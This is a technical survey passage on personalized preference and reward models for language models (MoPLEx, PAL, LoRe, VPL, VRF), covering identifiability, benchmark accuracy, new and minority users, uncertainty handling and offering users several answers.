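A finite mixture gives each type its own scorer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit a mixture of *Plackett–Luce* models, which extend Bradley–Terry to rankings. These models assume that a person picks the best answer by the Boltzmann rule, then the best of those remaining, and so on. They adapt an earlier theorem that $k$ types are not identifiable from rankings of $m$ answers when $m\le 2k-1$, so identifying even two types requires rankings of at least four answers.

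Suppose half of a population ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If the halves instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, anonymous rankings of any three answers would look the same. Such rankings therefore can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, but one identified person's choices between A and B and between C and D would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that binary comparisons may not be enough to separate groups of people and call for ternary or otherwise richer feedback.

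Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings without asking people for more judgments. They have a language model write more answers and assume that every type of person would rank these below the original ones. When they checked this with a trained scorer, over 81% of the new answers scored lower. The longer rankings contain no new information from people, so they satisfy the conditions for identifiability only because of this assumption.

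MoPLEx worked well on two datasets when it had the right number of types. In UltraFeedback, where the types are four scoring criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, it matched 71% of rankings to the right criterion. Three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models reached at most 27%, barely better than guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for the best single scorer. On PERSONA, which has 12 demographic profiles, it ordered 76% correctly and the best single scorer 58%, while the Bradley–Terry mixtures did worse than the single scorer.

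Longer rankings explain only part of this. When Li and colleagues broke the rankings into pairs, accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 75.0% to 71.6%, still well above that of the earlier mixtures. Each test ranking also stands alone, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a new person who has given a few answers.

### Between the types

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows people to fall between types. Each user has an *ideal point* in the space where the network represents answers, and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes that all users share, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If there are two prototypes, one for three-page reports and one for nine-page reports, a user can want six pages but not one. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. Before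 it has any data on that user, it can use the average of earlier users. Chen and colleagues also criticise existing datasets, because annotators who follow a rigid rubric leave little disagreement to learn from.

*Low-rank* models drop the ideal points and weight a few shared scorers directly:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^K w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $w_{u,k}$ the weight that user $u$ puts on scorer $k$. In *LoRe* (2025), a new user needs only a handful of comparisons, because the system already has the scorers and estimates just the weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on it by separating what users have in common from the directions in which they diverge. As with the Gaussian process models for crowds, people can differ in only $K$ independent ways.

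Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a user by a hidden vector $z$ with a prior $p(z)$. One network, the encoder, reads a user's past choices $D_u$ and returns a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$ as an approximate posterior. Another network scores answers given $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

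The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps each user's distribution close to the prior unless their choices give reason to move away from it. The prior on $z$ is simple, but the scoring network can turn it into a complicated distribution over reward functions, including one with several peaks. Poddar and colleagues tested this method, VPL, on simulated users. With two users, one choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, VPL predicted 75% of choices and a pooled scorer predicted 50%. With four such users, VPL predicted 61% and the pooled scorer 53%. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so the pooled scorer had little chance of doing well.

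*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduced *variational reward factorisation* (VRF), which combines the last two ideas. VRF gives each user and each of the $K$ shared scorers a Gaussian distribution. The closer a user's distribution is to a scorer's, the more weight that scorer gets. The prior for users is an equally weighted mixture of the scorers' Gaussians, so users can vary continuously but are expected to cluster around $K$ centres.

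### Does personalising improve predictions?

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on users who were not in the training data. The PersonalLLM dataset has synthetic preferences, and the table uses its most diverse version. TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries, and PRISM contains choices by people from many countries, often on controversial topics.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
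|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

Only VRF beat the pooled scorer on all three. The other personal models did worse than the pooled scorer on PersonalLLM, where personalization could have helped most. Even VRF's advantage was at most two percentage points on the real choices.

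*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap in favour of pooling, based on choices by 854 people on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare unnamed chatbots. A pooled scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter language model predicted 68% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM. Of the personal models built on the same language model, PAL predicted 57% and 54%, and VPL 55% and 58%. The comparison is uneven because the pooled scorer also learned from many users who had made too few choices for the personal models to use.

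Their own method has a language model write a short description of each user from past choices. When a language model judge was given these descriptions and a few example choices, with no further training, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 54% to 62%. Adding them to the pooled scorer made no clear difference. Past choices were more useful than demographic details. On PRISM, the largest judge correctly predicted 54% of choices with or without demographics, and 58% with examples of the user's earlier choices.

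Accuracy of about 60% on real choices could mean that the personal models are poor or that there is little to personalise. In the example with answers A and B, a system that knew each person's group could predict 82% of choices in the divided population, while a pooled scorer would get 54%. If everyone were nearly indifferent, no system could do better than 54%. Repeated votes from the same people would show how much accuracy could improve, but these benchmarks measure only whether a model predicts single choices.

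### How diverse the users must be

A low-rank model learns the shared scorers from its existing users, so those users must differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a *greedy* learner, which repeatedly fits the model to all choices so far and favours answers that score well, without exploring on purpose. The paper's *diversity condition* is that any change to the shared scorers that could alter someone's best answer would also affect some user's choices. If the condition holds, the greedy learner's total loss stays bounded however long it runs. If it fails, the worst-case loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

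Users with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two scorers satisfy the condition, but users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) may not, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount changes neither user's choices. In a simulation with ten users and ten scorers that met the condition, the greedy learner made nearly all its mistakes early.

Kang's claim that the diversity condition is necessary is less secure than the claim that it is sufficient. Kang also assumes that the possible models form a compact set and that, under each model, every user's best answer outscores the others by at least a fixed margin. Models with almost equal scores must then recommend the same answers. This seems to guarantee the diversity condition, and if it does, the lower bound never applies. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset needs only compactness and the margin.

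The theorems also cover a fixed group of users, whose choices may not reveal what a newcomer wants. If all earlier users weighted two scorers equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two scores. The choices of a newcomer with weights (1, −1) depend on the difference, about which the system has learned nothing.

### New users and minorities

PRISM users have 5.7 conversations each on average, so the prior strongly influences what a system predicts for a new user. Suppose that 5% of people favour B with log-odds of 3 and the other 95% favour A with log-odds of 1. If a new user from the minority chooses B each time, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 5% to 16% after one choice, 40% after two and 70% after three. A system that assigns people to their most probable type would show them A until they had made the third choice. One that maximises expected reward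 would switch to B after the second, because it treats the minority's larger log-odds as meaning that they care three times as much. This assumes that log-odds measure how much people care and not just how consistently they choose.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, PReF, the low-rank method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), predicted 94% of choices by users in its PersonalLLM training data but only 81% of choices by new users. VRF's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when the new user had supplied only one comparison. Replacing VRF's mixture prior with a standard Gaussian lowered accuracy on all three datasets, which supports the idea that a prior fitted to the population helps when there is little personal data.

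A model can have high overall accuracy and still serve a minority badly. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users who agree on the best and worst of four pets but disagree about the two in between. A scorer fitted to their pooled choices predicted 95% of all choices but only 63% of those on which the users differed. A model can also match the overall shares of answers while misrepresenting each group. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall share of 50%. Checking smaller groups would expose this error, but estimates become less certain as groups get smaller.

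### What the models do with uncertainty

Of the eight personal models described here, PAL, LoRe, PReF and Reward Basis Decomposition keep a single set of weights for each user. MoPLEx calculates a probability for each type but assigns each ranking to the most probable type. Only VPL, VRF and VPL's successor in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keep a distribution over a user's hidden vector.

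All eight use empirical Bayes for the shared part of the model, such as the prototypes or scorers, and keep a single best estimate of it.

| Model | How people can differ | Use of uncertainty about a user |
|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | $K$ types | Weights rankings during training |
| PAL, LoRe | Weights on $K$ shared parts | None |
| PReF | Weights on $K$ shared parts | Chooses the next question |
| VPL | Continuum | Chooses questions, in simulated control tasks |
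| Swap-guided successor to VPL | Continuum | Reduces the user's influence on scores |
| VRF | Continuum around $K$ centres | Makes predictions less confident |

VRF's method shows the difference between discounting and deferring. For a pair of answers, it calculates the mean μ and variance $s^2$ of the score difference across the shared scorers, weighted by the user's weights. The predicted probability is

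$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

If a user has weight 0.6 on a scorer that puts A ahead by 1 and weight 0.4 on one that puts B ahead by 3, then μ is −0.6, $s^2$ is 3.84, and the correction moves the probability of A from 0.35 to 0.41. The correction brings predictions closer to the actual rates. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 8.4 percentage points for the pooled scorer and 2.7 for VRF. But the correction divides μ by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so the system still picks B. If the weights are the probabilities that the user belongs to the two groups from the earlier example, letting the user choose would have been worth 0.38 more than picking B.

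The variance is also an imperfect guide to when to ask the user a question. A user known to like two styles equally can have the same weights as one the system knows little about. VRF keeps a separate variance for the user's own distribution, but the formula that combines several choices depends only on how precise each one is, so four contradictory choices reduce that variance as much as four equally precise ones that agree.

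PReF and VPL choose questions for what the answers would reveal about the user, though neither calculates whether an answer would improve the decision at hand enough to justify asking. PReF starts with a random comparison, then picks each new one based on the remaining uncertainty. VPL looks for the set of questions whose answers would reveal the most about $z$. In simulated control tasks, it reached the same performance with half as many questions as random selection needed. Poddar and colleagues suggest that this approach could transfer to language models.

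That calculation would need the size of a possible loss, which comparisons measure poorly. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely between users, so for some tasks they replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to the alternatives in the data. This made training easier, but it gives nearly the same value, close to zero, to an outcome that is worse by 3 and one that is worse by 50. The system had reason to ask about type C because of a small chance of a loss of 50.

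### Letting the user pick

A system can also offer several answers instead of inferring which one a user prefers. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) have a language model write $k$ answers and let the user choose. They prove that a suitably trained model can guarantee a $k/(k+1)$ chance that a random user likes at least one of its $k$ answers as much as any given competing answer, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine.

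Letting a model offer several answers may help little under standard training, which can lead it to give the majority's favourite almost every time. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a model that writes A twice gives the second group no real choice. Under Cai and Zheng's guarantee, a model that offers two answers must at least sometimes include any answer that is the favourite of more than a third of users, so it could not always leave out B. To cover an answer favoured by just over 2% of users, the model would have to offer 49 answers.
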